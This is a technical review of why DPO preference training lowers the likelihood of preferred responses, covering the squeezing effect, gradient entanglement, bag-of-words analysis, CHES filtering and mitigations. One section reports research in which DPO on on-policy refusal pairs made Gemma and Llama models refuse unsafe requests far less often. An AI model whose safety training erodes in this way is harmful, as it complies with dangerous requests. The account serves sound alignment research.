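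The SFT before DPO can't easily explain why "Yes" gained probability, because Razin and colleagues used only "No", "Never", "Maybe" and "Perhaps" as SFT labels for the kind of prompt on which "No" was later preferred. They report similar results for models without this SFT stage, and for IPO, a related loss that has a fixed target margin instead of rewarding ever larger ones.

### From tokens to whole responses

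For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similar formula. If a response z starts with a different token from both y+ and y−, the rate of change of its log-probability is proportional to

c + ⟨W_z1, W_y+1 − W_y−1⟩ + Σ β+ · ⟨h_z, h_y+⟩ − Σ β− · ⟨h_z, h_y−⟩

The first inner product compares the opening tokens, as before. The sums compare the hidden embeddings at every pair of positions, one in z and the other in y+ or y−. The coefficients β have the same form as the α coefficients behind the CHES score, but they compare z with the two training responses. If z instead begins like y+, additional terms generally raise its probability, and if it begins like y−, they lower it.

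The difficulty is that, although the α coefficients are mostly positive, nobody knows which signs are typical for an arbitrary response z, so resembling the preferred response could either raise or lower z's probability. Razin and colleagues leave the general question open. Their main experiment on longer text, covered in the next section, uses refusals of unsafe requests because the model's answers to these are easy to sort into good and bad.

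### A bag of words

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* shows exactly where the probability goes in a much cruder model, a bag-of-words model. This model ignores word order and context, and draws every token independently from the same distribution. If θ contains one logit per token and c(y) counts how often each token occurs in y, the probability of a response y of a given length is proportional to exp( c(y) · θ ).

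Suppose both responses have n tokens and all the logits start at zero.

1. The gradient of log π(y+) minus that of log π(y−) is Δ = c(y+) − c(y−), the difference in token counts. The normalising terms cancel because the responses are equally long.
2. Every DPO step therefore moves θ in the same direction, and after any number of steps θ = τ · Δ, where τ is the total distance moved.
3. As τ grows, the model puts more and more of its probability on the token with the largest entry in Δ.
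4. The likeliest response of length n is that token repeated n times.

Suppose the preferred response is "it is very good", the dispreferred one is "it is very bad", and the vocabulary contains only these five words. Δ is +1 for "good", −1 for "bad" and 0 for the other three.

| τ | it is very good | it is very bad | good good good good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| 0.6 | 0.0022 | 0.0007 | 0.013 |
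| 2 | 0.0006 | 0.00001 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 3 × 10^−7 | 10^−11 | 0.92 |

The margin grows throughout, while the preferred response first gains probability and then loses nearly all of it. The paper proves that an upper bound on the preferred response's probability never rises, and that the bound falls whenever the counts of more than one token differ. The probability can still rise at first, as it does here, because the bound starts at 1, far above it.

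The preferred response falls furthest behind when the two responses are similar. In the example, its log-probability falls behind that of the repeated word by 3τ. For two 200-word responses without repeated words that differ in a single word, the gap would be 199τ. If they had no words in common, the preferred response would not fall behind. The paper concludes that early stopping involves a trade-off, since a run long enough to learn from very different pairs may already have sharply lowered the probability of the preferred responses in similar pairs.

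The prediction of endless repetition depends on the assumption that the model has no context, so that raising a word's probability at one position raises it equally at every other. A real language model can learn to write "good" after "very" without writing it everywhere.

### How the three accounts fit together

All three are special cases of the first-order formula behind gradient entanglement. A small DPO step changes the log-probability of any response z by approximately C · ⟨∇log π(z), g+ − g−⟩, so z gains if its gradient points in the direction of the step. The accounts differ in which parameters they let training change and in how much of the step they include:

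| Account | What training can change | Part of the step | What gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeezing effect | Logits in one context | Lowering y− | The output that was already likeliest |
| Moving embedding | Hidden embeddings and unembeddings | Both halves | Tokens aligned with W+ − W− |
| Bag of words | One set of logits for all positions | Both halves | Repetitions of the most distinguishing token |

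In all three accounts, probability can move to text that no judge has compared with the preferred response. In each, the destination depends on the model's existing probabilities, its internal vectors or word counts, none of which measures quality. The dispreferred response helps set the direction of the training step in all three, so it can affect the probability of even unrelated text.

The three accounts differ on which pairs are most dangerous. In the squeezing account, the main risk is a dispreferred response that the model already considers unlikely. In the other two, the main risk is that the responses are similar, which leaves only a small difference for training to amplify. A pair can have either property without the other. For example, two refusals sampled from the same model are similar and fairly likely. A clumsy answer from a weaker model may be unlikely and very different from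 the preferred one.

Part of the disagreement about which tokens gain comes from measuring the gains in different units. The theorem by Razin and colleagues ranks tokens by their change in log-probability. A token that goes from 10^−9 to 10^−7 gains a great deal on that scale but will still almost never appear. The change in a token's probability is roughly its current probability times its change in log-probability, so the tokens that absorb most of the lost probability must align with the step and already be reasonably likely. This is compatible with Ren and Sutherland's finding that top choices gain.

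Each of these accounts leaves out something essential about long responses. The squeezing calculation treats one position at a time, and the most likely token at each position need not lead to the most likely complete response. The embedding theorem covers complete responses, but it treats every hidden embedding as independent and has coefficients of unknown sign. The bag-of-words model can predict which response gains the probability only because it has no grammar or context. In practice, finding out where the probability went requires sampling from the trained model and reading the results.

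### Negative gradients in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also pushes down outputs that score badly, so squeezing can occur there too. Ren and Sutherland cite Choshen and colleagues, whose model's output distribution became more peaked when the rewards were shifted from a range of 0 to 1 to a range of −0.5 to 0.5. After the shift, training lowered the probability of bad outputs instead of raising it less than that of good ones. Ren and Sutherland also argue that PPO, an algorithm often used for RLHF, avoids large downward pushes on outputs that are already unlikely. PPO trains on the model's own samples, which seldom include such outputs, and it stops pushing a token's probability down once that probability has fallen by a set fraction since sampling. Their theory assumes fixed responses, so it does not apply directly to training on the model's own samples, and they leave the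 token-by-token analysis to future work.

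## When does a fall in likelihood do harm?

A fall in the likelihood of preferred responses does harm when the lost probability goes to worse text. The clearest documented case comes from safety training. But DPO has also made many models better at following instructions, which Razin and colleagues take as a sign that displacement is often benign in instruction tuning.

### Refusal training that reduced refusals

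Razin and colleagues set out to improve two models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They took unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a public test of whether models refuse harmful requests, and built an on-policy dataset for each model:

1. The model wrote two responses to every prompt.
2. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal.
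3. A refusal always beat a non-refusal. If both responses had the same label, a reward model picked the better one.
4. The researchers ran DPO on 85% of the prompts and kept the rest for testing.

| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and the drops on the test prompts were similar. The loss fell as intended, but the preferred responses became less likely. Safety training often trades off against helpfulness, but Razin and colleagues trained the models only to refuse, and both models refused less.

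This happened because, for over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so the label ranked one refusal above another without indicating that a harmful answer would be worse than either. Two refusals also have a lot in common, so making one less likely tends to make the other less likely too. The probability can then shift to compliance, much as training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" more likely.

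Few pairs can have compared a refusal with a harmful answer. A model's refusal rate equals its share of pairs with two refusals plus half its share of mixed pairs, which have one. If 74.4% of Llama's sampled responses were refusals, and more than 70% of its pairs had two refusals, then fewer than 9% of its pairs were mixed and more than 21% had no refusal. In a pair with no refusal, even the preferred response is an answer the model should not give. The dataset therefore taught refusal much less directly than the labelling rule suggests.

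To test whether the pairs of non-refusals caused all the harm, Razin and colleagues trained the models on double refusals alone and on double non-refusals alone. In both cases, preferred responses lost probability and refusal rates dropped as they had on the full dataset. The result for double refusals is more striking because those pairs contain no harmful answer to imitate. The reward model's ranking of refusals doesn't explain the drop, since breaking ties at random led to similar results.

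On a comparison dataset, with responses from many other models and labels from people, preferred responses became more likely and the refusal rate did not collapse. Filtering the original data or adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the drop. The experiment covered only two fairly small models, and it measured whether a model refused, not how useful its answer would be to an attacker. Still, it shows that training on a preference dataset with no wrong labels can produce the opposite of the intended behaviour.

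Preference pairs in which both answers are good may cause similar trouble in ordinary conversation. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (Lan, 2026) gives an example of a pair whose responses scored 0.95 and 0.91 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. It also shows a model's good answers becoming verbose and low-scoring after standard DPO-style training. These are illustrations, so they don't indicate how common the problem is.

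### Tasks with a correct answer

In mathematics, the preferred response is often a verified solution that the model should learn to produce. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four earlier papers in which DPO tended to make models worse at mathematics and reasoning. It links this to displacement because only a few responses to such a problem are correct. When a correct proof step loses probability, most of the possible replacements are wrong, whereas a good piece of travel advice has many good alternatives that could gain the probability it loses.

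The argument is plausible, but the likelihood of one solution can fall without a fall in accuracy, because a correct solution can be worded in many ways and probability can move from one wording to another. In the experiments by Yan and colleagues described earlier, the only data that made preferred solutions less likely also produced the most accurate 33B model. The fall in that run was tiny, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of a large one.

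The preferred response may also be wrong, even on a task with a correct answer. Delta learning, which Olmo 3's developers used, requires only that the preferred response be better than the dispreferred one. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) discusses work by Yao and colleagues, who used pairs in which both responses were verifiably wrong but the preferred one was closer to the truth. Training on these pairs could improve results on biography writing and on Knowledge Crosswords, a question-answering benchmark. A developer who uses such data has no reason to want the preferred responses to become more likely.

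### The argument that a fall is to be expected

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q\**, argue that under a common training recipe, preferred responses ought to lose probability. Their argument starts from an identity about responses sampled from the reference model:

E[ log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) ] = −KL(π_ref ‖ π), with y sampled from π_ref

The KL divergence here averages over the reference model's responses, whereas the penalty in RLHF averages over the trained model's. The divergence here is positive once training has changed the model, which means that responses sampled from the reference model have lost log-probability on average.

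Suppose the reference model gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each, and training changes these to 0.8 and 0.2. The log-probability of the first rises by ln 1.6 = 0.47 and that of the second falls by 0.92, so the average change is −0.22. Any other change would also give a negative average, because a loss of probability lowers the logarithm by more than an equal gain raises it.

If prior SFT on the preferred responses has taught the reference model to match their distribution exactly, the preferred responses are in effect samples from the reference model. Their average implicit reward is then −β · KL(π_ref ‖ π), which can't be positive. On this view, a fall in their average log-likelihood is simply a result of the model moving away from the reference.

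Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues support this with runs on the TL;DR summaries using Pythia-2.8B. The implicit rewards of both preferred and rejected responses declined when they ran SFT first, but those of preferred responses stayed above zero when they skipped it.

### Does the premise hold?

The argument depends on how closely the reference model matches the preferred responses. If q is the distribution those responses come from, the general identity is

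E[ log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) ] = KL(q ‖ π_ref) − KL(q ‖ π), with y sampled from q

The first term on the right is zero only if the reference matches q exactly. Otherwise, the model can move closer to q, and preferred responses become more likely on average whenever DPO moves it closer. After a short round of SFT, the reference usually still differs from q.

The argument holds even without a perfect match, as long as SFT has raised the average log-probability of the preferred responses as far as the network's parameters allow. Any further change can then only lower that average. At that maximum, the upward gradients g+ average to zero over the dataset. Every pair starts DPO with the same weight, so a first step on the whole dataset would consist entirely of the downward push on dispreferred responses. The argument therefore gets stronger the longer SFT has run, which fits Ren and Sutherland's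 finding that likelihoods fell faster under DPO after more SFT.

The premise fails for on-policy pairs, even though both responses do come from the reference model. A judge has sorted them, so the preferred ones are no longer a typical sample. The identity still applies to the two responses taken together. If m is the average rise in the margin, then for fresh pairs sampled in the same way, the average changes in log-probability are:

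- m/2 − KL(π_ref ‖ π) for the preferred response;
- −m/2 − KL(π_ref ‖ π) for the dispreferred response.

The dispreferred response must lose probability, but the preferred one loses probability only if the KL divergence exceeds half the rise in the margin. In the two-response example, suppose each pair contains both responses and the judge always prefers the one that rose to 0.8. The margin has risen by ln 4 = 1.39 and the KL divergence is 0.22, so the preferred response has gained 0.47 in log-probability. The refusal experiment used on-policy pairs, so the expected-fall argument doesn't explain the drop in preferred refusals there.

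Razin and colleagues also observed displacement in base models without SFT, so prior SFT is not its only cause. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues have identified one condition that makes a fall likely. Their argument has no bearing on whether the fall does harm, because the KL divergence measures how far the model has moved, not whether its responses have improved. They warn that DPO after SFT lowers the likelihood of all the data in favour of extrapolated responses, which could lead to overfitting.

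### How likelihood relates to quality

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the best models were not those whose preferred responses had lost the least likelihood, which suggests that falling likelihood is not harmful in itself. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the TL;DR summaries, using DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of β. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

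As preferred responses on held-out prompts became less likely, the win rate rose at first but declined beyond a certain point. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues conclude that falling likelihoods are not necessarily a problem and are even necessary for improvement. They are necessary only in a rather weak sense. If preferred responses are distributed like the reference model's outputs, any change in the model lowers their average likelihood, whether the model improves or gets worse.

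The decline could also begin early. With weak KL constraints, most 6.9B runs reached their best win rate within the first quarter of one pass through the data. The 1B model moved further from its reference and deteriorated almost immediately, while the 6.9B model was less prone to decline, especially under IPO.

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar hump in larger models. They trained 7B and 35B versions of Cohere's Command R on UltraFeedback and on a private dataset of over 100,000 pairs, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss with six settings of the main hyperparameter for each. They then used a reward model to estimate the probability that each output for 433 prompts would beat the output of a competitor such as GPT-3.5-Turbo.

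The best checkpoints tended to have likelihoods in the middle of the range, rather than the highest likelihood for preferred responses and the lowest for dispreferred ones. A curve with one bend fitted the relationship between preferred likelihood and win probability better than a straight line, with an error about 24% lower for the 7B model and 26% lower for the 35B model. Response length didn't explain the pattern, as its correlation with likelihood was weak and not statistically significant.

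Shi and colleagues attribute the early improvement to diversity. Models that gave preferred responses a lower likelihood used more varied wording across their outputs, which helped up to a point. Shi and colleagues also describe two signs that the likelihood has fallen too far, both based on the model's ten most likely next tokens.

One sign is a reversal in entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over those ten tokens. Suppose the preferred response's token has a probability of 0.8 at some position and a single alternative has 0.2. The entropy is 0.72 bits. If the preferred token falls to 0.5, the two tokens are equally likely and the entropy rises to 1 bit. If it falls further to 0.2, the entropy drops back to 0.72 bits, because the alternative now has a probability of 0.8. In the DPO and IPO runs, entropy and win probability often began to fall at the same point.

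The other sign, which appeared in the hinge-loss runs, is a decline in the total probability of the top ten tokens. The model then picks unlikely tokens more often and may, for example, switch language mid-answer.

The result was different on NaturalQuestionsOpen and TriviaQA, two sets of short factual questions, where models that gave preferred responses a higher likelihood also scored better. This fits the idea that a fall in likelihood is more harmful when a question has few correct answers. But the likelihoods were measured on UltraFeedback responses, not on the answers to these questions, so the correlation may only show that models lose factual knowledge as training moves them away from their starting point.

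Both studies found that output can improve when likelihood falls moderately, and that quality tends to decline after a large fall. But the checkpoints they compare also differ in training time and hyperparameters, so the studies can't show that the fall in likelihood caused either change.

### Removing half of the gradient

In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether the downward push on dispreferred responses is useful. They split the DPO gradient into its positive half, which raises the likelihood of preferred responses, and its negative half, which lowers the likelihood of dispreferred ones. They trained Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B on UltraFeedback after SFT on a separate dataset.

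To find out what each half contributes, they had the finished model answer a set of held-out prompts. They then calculated, at earlier checkpoints, whether a small step along each half would have made those answers more or less likely. On prompts from HH-RLHF, a different source from the training data, the positive half at first moved the model towards its final answers and the negative half moved it away. Later in training this reversed. On prompts from UltraFeedback itself, which they tested with Pythia, most of the movement towards the final answers came from the positive half.

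A half that moves the model away from its final answers might be interfering with training, in which case removing it should help. Wang and colleagues tried this in two ways:

- They started from the SFT model and trained with only the positive half during the early phase, up to step 3,000 for Pythia and step 120 for Qwen.
- They took a standard DPO checkpoint from the later phase, at step 6,000 for Pythia and step 180 for Qwen, and continued with only the negative half.

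Both changes lowered the win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which a judge model compares answers to general instructions. Each half was therefore useful even while it opposed the model's eventual direction. Wang and colleagues suggest that the opposing half acts as a regulariser, keeping the other half from going too far.

Training on the positive half alone amounts to SFT on the preferred responses, weighted as in DPO. This removes the push most responsible for displacement, and it produced a worse model. But the change also removed everything the model could learn from the dispreferred responses, so the result doesn't show that the fall in likelihood was itself beneficial.

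The same paper tests a schedule that shifts weight from the positive half to the negative half during training. On Qwen3-1.7B, several versions reached win rates of 84% to 88%, compared with 72% for standard DPO. On Llama-3-8B, they reached 70% to 78%, compared with 67%. For general instruction following, weighting the negative half heavily late in training can therefore help. Wang and colleagues did not test the schedule on refusals, where the negative half may lower the likelihood of the behaviour that developers want.

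### What separates harmless from harmful cases

A fall in likelihood could do harm with the refusal data because the models already refused most prompts, both responses in a pair were usually refusals, and the obvious alternative to refusing was much worse. In general conversation, the alternatives to a helpful answer are mostly other helpful answers, so the same fall can go unnoticed. Mathematics lies in between, because a solution can be worded in many ways but few results are correct.

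A fall in the preferred response's likelihood is desirable if that response is worse than what the model usually writes, as in much of UltraFeedback for a strong model. Even in conversation or summarisation, a model can move so far from its starting point that its responses get worse.

Average log-probability records none of these differences. The following example shows two possible outcomes of training on one mathematics problem:

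| Response | Before | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred: a correct solution | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Dispreferred: a wrong solution | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Other correct solutions | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Other wrong solutions | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| All correct solutions | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The preferred solution loses the same amount of log-probability in both outcomes, and the DPO loss is identical, but accuracy rises to 75% in one and falls to 25% in the other.

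Averaging over pairs can also hide large falls in a few of them. If 90 preferred responses each gain one unit of log-probability and 10 each lose 20, the average change is −1.1. That looks like a slight general decline, but the 10 might be the responses to all the safety prompts in the dataset.

The log-probability of a single response is also a sum over its tokens, so a few tokens can account for most of a change in it. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) measured how each token's log-probability changed when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on UltraFeedback. Most tokens changed by less than 2.5 units in either direction, but the token that fell most in each response typically fell by about 10. If the changes followed a bell curve with 95% of them within 2.5 units, the largest fall among 200 tokens would be about 3.4. Im and colleagues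 conclude that a small set of outlier tokens causes much of the displacement, which would explain how a model's writing can improve while its preferred responses become less likely. For example, if two tokens in a 200-token response each lost 10 units and the other 198 each gained 0.05, the response's log-probability would still fall by 10.1.

Whether a fall in likelihood does harm depends on which tokens it affects. A fall of 10 nats in log-likelihood makes a token about 22,000 times less likely. If that token is an unusual adjective, the model will produce a different one, but if it is the first word of a refusal, the model may no longer refuse, even if each later word remains as likely as before given the words that precede it.

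Training can also do damage when the likelihood of preferred responses holds steady. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) studies a length-normalised version of DPO with an added SFT term that largely prevents preferred responses from losing probability. The trained models still got worse at tasks the training did not target.

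## Which training pairs cause it, and does changing the data help?

Some preference pairs cause much more displacement than others, so a developer might prevent it by finding those pairs and removing or replacing them. Gradient entanglement suggests looking for pairs with similar responses, but similarity can be measured in several ways. An early proposed measure was edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. Razin and colleagues trace the idea to Pal and colleagues, who showed in controlled settings that training on pairs with a small edit distance can make preferred responses less likely.

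Edit distance ignores the meaning of the text and the model being trained. "I can't help with that" and "Sorry, this isn't something I do" have few words in common, but a model may represent them in nearly the same way. The CHES score, which compares the model's hidden embeddings of the two responses, can detect this similarity.

### Ranking pairs by similarity

Razin and colleagues compared the measures on 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and 9,691 from AlpacaFarm, a collection of human preferences. They used OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, and proceeded as follows:

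1. They scored every pair by CHES, by edit distance (normalised for length), and by the inner product of the two responses' last hidden embeddings.
2. For each measure, they took five subsets of 512 pairs, centred on the 0th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 100th percentiles of similarity.
3. They ran DPO on each subset separately for one pass and recorded the average change in the log-probability of its preferred responses.

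On UltraFeedback, the CHES ranking matched the severity of displacement exactly in all three models. Preferred responses lost a lot of log-probability in the subsets with the highest scores and gained some in those with the lowest. Edit distance and last embedding did not predict displacement. Preferred responses became more likely in almost every subset chosen by either measure, and the few decreases were small. Results were similar on AlpacaFarm and with the IPO loss.

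This doesn't refute the earlier finding about edit distance. UltraFeedback's responses come from many different models, so even its closest pairs probably differ by much more than a word or two. The runs were also very short, at 16 updates of 32 pairs each. Preferred responses often gain probability before they lose it, so some of the subsets that showed gains might have shown losses in a longer run.

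Response length further complicates the result, because a longer dispreferred response tends to raise the CHES score. One of the highest-scoring pairs for Llama has a preferred response of 210 tokens and a dispreferred response of 425. In one of the lowest-scoring pairs, the preferred response is a 508-token recipe for crab bisque, and the dispreferred response is 16 tokens long and contains no recipe.

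Length may be part of the cause. A response's gradient is a sum over its tokens, so a longer dispreferred response will usually have a larger gradient, which is one of the conditions for the preferred response to lose probability. But Razin and colleagues didn't test how well the length difference alone predicts displacement, so it's unclear how much the embeddings improve the prediction.

Filtering by the raw score would mostly keep pairs with long preferred responses, which could teach the model to be wordy. Razin and colleagues therefore filter by the length-normalised version.

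### Filtering the refusal data

They tested the filter on the data that had made two models refuse fewer unsafe requests. For each model, they kept the 5% of training pairs with the lowest normalised scores. They compared this with adding an SFT term to the loss and with training on the "gold" pairs mentioned earlier, which are human-labelled and each contain one refusal and one non-refusal.

| Training | Change in preferred log-probability, Gemma-2B-IT | Same, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
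|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Dropped sharply |
| All pairs, with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not drop |
| Gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not drop |
| Lowest-scoring 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the SFT term |

Filtering fixed the refusal rate but did not stop displacement. In Gemma, the log-probability of the preferred refusals still fell by more than three quarters as much as it did without filtering, yet the model refused more often. The lost probability presumably went to other refusals, which would make the displacement benign.

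The CHES score is meant to predict how much the preferred response's probability falls, not which responses gain that probability, so the benefit of filtering by it may have a simpler explanation. Pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to have higher scores than mixed pairs, so the filter favoured pairs that matched a refusal with a harmful answer. The judge model had already labelled every response, so a developer could select the mixed pairs directly. Razin and colleagues did not include that rule in their comparison, so one can't tell whether the score was needed.

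The filter also removes nearly all the data, keeping 5% of about 370 training pairs, or 18. Keeping up to 15%, or about 55 pairs, also worked, but refusal rates dropped again when more were kept. At most 9% of Llama's pairs can have been mixed, so a 15% subset must contain some pairs of the same type, and training evidently still works with a few of them.

For a narrow goal such as refusing, a few dozen pairs may be enough. But at a retention rate of 15%, a developer who wanted 5,000 pairs would have to generate and judge responses to about 33,000 prompts.

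Razin and colleagues leave open whether filtering helps with general instruction following. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, training Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback and measuring its win rate on AlpacaEval 2. DPO on all pairs reached 16.8%. Selecting 90% of the pairs by CHES score reduced this to 13.9%, and selecting half reduced it to 11.9%, close to the model's 10.2% before preference training. The standard error for plain DPO was 1.3 points, so the first drop could be noise, but the second is less likely to be.

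Training on half the pairs also means half as many updates, and a random half might have done just as badly. Still, the result fits the view that displacement is often harmless in general conversation, where filtering discards useful data to prevent a problem that may not exist. Scoring also takes time, and Pang and colleagues needed 50 minutes on eight H100 processors to compute CHES scores for 60,000 pairs, compared with about 40 minutes for training.

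### Teaching the model both responses first

Ren and Sutherland keep all the pairs and change the stage before DPO. They run SFT on both responses of each pair, rather than only the preferred one, and then apply DPO as usual. By their account, the squeezing effect is strongest when DPO pushes down an output that is already unlikely. Training on the rejected responses first makes them more likely, which should weaken the effect.

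In the earlier example with four outputs, D had a probability of 0.02, and a step against it raised only the most likely output, A. Suppose SFT on both responses has changed the probabilities of A, B, C and D to 0.50, 0.13, 0.07 and 0.30. By the formula for small steps, any output other than D gains if its probability exceeds 0.062, so a step against D raises A, B and C.

Gradient entanglement provides another argument for the method. G+ and G− are the averages of g+ and g− over the dataset. As explained earlier, G+ is zero once SFT on the preferred responses can raise their average log-probability no further, which leaves only the downward push. If SFT on both responses has instead raised their combined average log-probability as far as it can, G+ + G− is zero. The first DPO step then follows G+ − G− = 2G+, which raises the average log-probability of the preferred responses by a positive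 multiple of ‖G+‖², unless G+ is zero. This holds only for the start of DPO, and a short SFT stage won't reach that maximum.

Ren and Sutherland ran two epochs of SFT by each method, followed by identical DPO. The table gives the share of comparisons that the model taught both responses won against the one taught only the preferred responses:

| Epochs of DPO | Judged by ChatGPT | Judged by Claude |
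|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.54 |

Before DPO, the model trained on both the preferred and rejected responses was slightly worse than the baseline, as expected. After DPO it was better, although the size of its lead differed between the two judges. Other responses also lost probability more slowly during DPO than they did in the baseline. Because the win rates only compare the two models with each other, the lead after four epochs could come partly from the baseline getting worse.

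The method uses SFT to train the model on dispreferred responses before DPO, so it relies on those responses being acceptable. Ren and Sutherland say they often are. In safety training, however, a dispreferred response may give instructions for making a weapon. SFT would teach the model to write such instructions, DPO would then have to undo that, and a developer would need to check that DPO had succeeded.

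### Sampling from the model itself

On-policy sampling should also weaken the squeezing effect, for the reasons given earlier. Kim and colleagues argue that DPO gives no direct signal about responses outside the data, so it may never reinforce good responses that don't appear in any pair. They recommend training in rounds, with the latest model serving as the new reference and helping to generate new pairs, so that the data gradually shift towards better responses.

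But the refusal failure happened on on-policy data, while the gold pairs, all from other models, caused no displacement. Sampling both responses from the same model makes each more probable, which reduces squeezing, but it also tends to make them more alike, which increases entanglement. The second effect seems to have mattered more in the refusal experiment. This doesn't show that off-policy data are safer, because the gold pairs also always set a refusal against a non-refusal, and the filtered pairs, which raised refusal rates, were on-policy too. A reasonable approach would be to sample from the model but keep only pairs that differ in the respect the developer cares about.

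Another option is to sample only the dispreferred responses from the current model. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) analyse this form of online DPO in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, using fixed, high-quality preferred responses. When β is small, every pair has a weight close to 1/2, and the downward pushes on the model's own responses cancel out over many samples, as in the earlier analysis of squeezing. Training then reduces to SFT on the preferred responses with a small penalty for moving away from the reference model, which should make the preferred responses more likely.

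In experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the two methods performed almost identically. On AlpacaEval 2, this form of DPO scored 19.0% and SFT 18.7% with prompts from Open Assistant 2, a public dataset of conversations. With prompts from UltraFeedback, DPO scored 37.6% and SFT 35.8%. These are length-controlled win rates, which correct for the judge's bias toward longer answers. Pan and colleagues compared benchmark scores, not log-probabilities, so the experiment supports the theory only indirectly. The approximation also gets worse as training widens the implicit-reward gaps, because the weights then differ from pair to pair. If the result is so close to SFT, there is little reason to generate new text throughout training.

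A small amount of on-policy data may provide much of the benefit. When 10% of the data had a dispreferred response from the model itself, the length-controlled win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%, and raising the share to 20% did not increase it further. With worse preferred responses, the same change raised the win rate only from 25.8% to 27.7%. In the dataset with better preferred responses, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, also rose slightly, but the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by about two points.

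### Pairs with a small difference in quality

Pairs can also be hard to learn from because their responses are almost equally good. Developers often discard such pairs as noise, and Pang and colleagues confirm that they are poor training data for DPO. They trained Llama-3-8B on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs from each of three difficulty levels, defined by the gap between the ratings a language model had given the two responses. The win rate fell as the gap narrowed.

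Their method, MixDPO, uses these pairs differently. It sorts the data from the largest rating gap to the smallest, applies DPO to most of it, and finishes with SFT on the preferred responses of the 7,387 pairs with the smallest gaps. The SFT stage has no downward push, so it can't cause displacement in the way DPO does. With Llama-3-8B, the results were:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
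|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 9.4% | 16.8% | 5.94 |
| SelectiveDPO, which discards difficult pairs | 8.9% | 30.4% | 5.82 |
| MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% | 6.17 |

On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, MixDPO scored lower than DPO with the same model, at 16.6% against 20.4% on one measure and 26.3% against 31.2% on the other. The paper's claim that MixDPO consistently improves on DPO is therefore too strong. With Mistral-7B, MixDPO matched or beat DPO on all three benchmarks.

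An ablation compared three ways of handling the difficult, small-gap pairs. After the same DPO stage on sorted data, training either continued with DPO on these pairs, dropped them, or used them for SFT. The SFT version had the best length-controlled win rate. But the method is sensitive to how many pairs go to SFT. When Pang and colleagues raised the threshold so that about half the dataset went to SFT, the length-controlled win rate fell to 3.8% and the raw win rate to 2.6%, which is worse than before preference training.

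MixDPO and CHES filtering probably select different pairs, so MixDPO challenges CHES filtering less than it appears to. Pang and colleagues attribute the trouble with small-gap pairs to displacement because they assume that responses with similar ratings are themselves similar. But when they measured similarity with a separate embedding model, pairs with smaller rating gaps tended to have more distant embeddings. They call this counterintuitive and suspect a limitation of the embedding model, but two good answers can easily take different approaches. During training on the three levels of difficulty, they tracked the loss, the accuracy and the implicit-reward gap, none of which shows whether preferred responses became less likely. Small-gap pairs may instead cause trouble because more of them are mislabelled, which would harm DPO more than SFT on a decent response.

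D'Oosterlinck and colleagues provide clearer evidence that similar pairs can be valuable under a different loss. Their largest gain came from using such a loss to train on pairs of the model's own answers and light revisions of them. Plain DPO barely improved the model on the same pairs.

### The quality of the preferred response

Pan and colleagues argue that developers should worry less about the gap and more about the preferred response. They collected five responses to each prompt and ranked them with a reward model as best, high, medium, low and worst. They then varied one side of the pair at a time. On UltraFeedback prompts, the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three runs, were:

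| Preferred | Dispreferred | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 33.6% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |

Improving the preferred response from low to best quality added 10.7 points, while worsening the dispreferred one from high to worst added 2.9. In a separate test that kept the preferred responses the same, widening the quality gap between preferred and dispreferred responses added at most 1.4 points. Plain DPO performed better when trained on best-over-high pairs, which have a fairly small gap, than on high-over-worst pairs, so a small gap need not be a problem if the preferred response is good.

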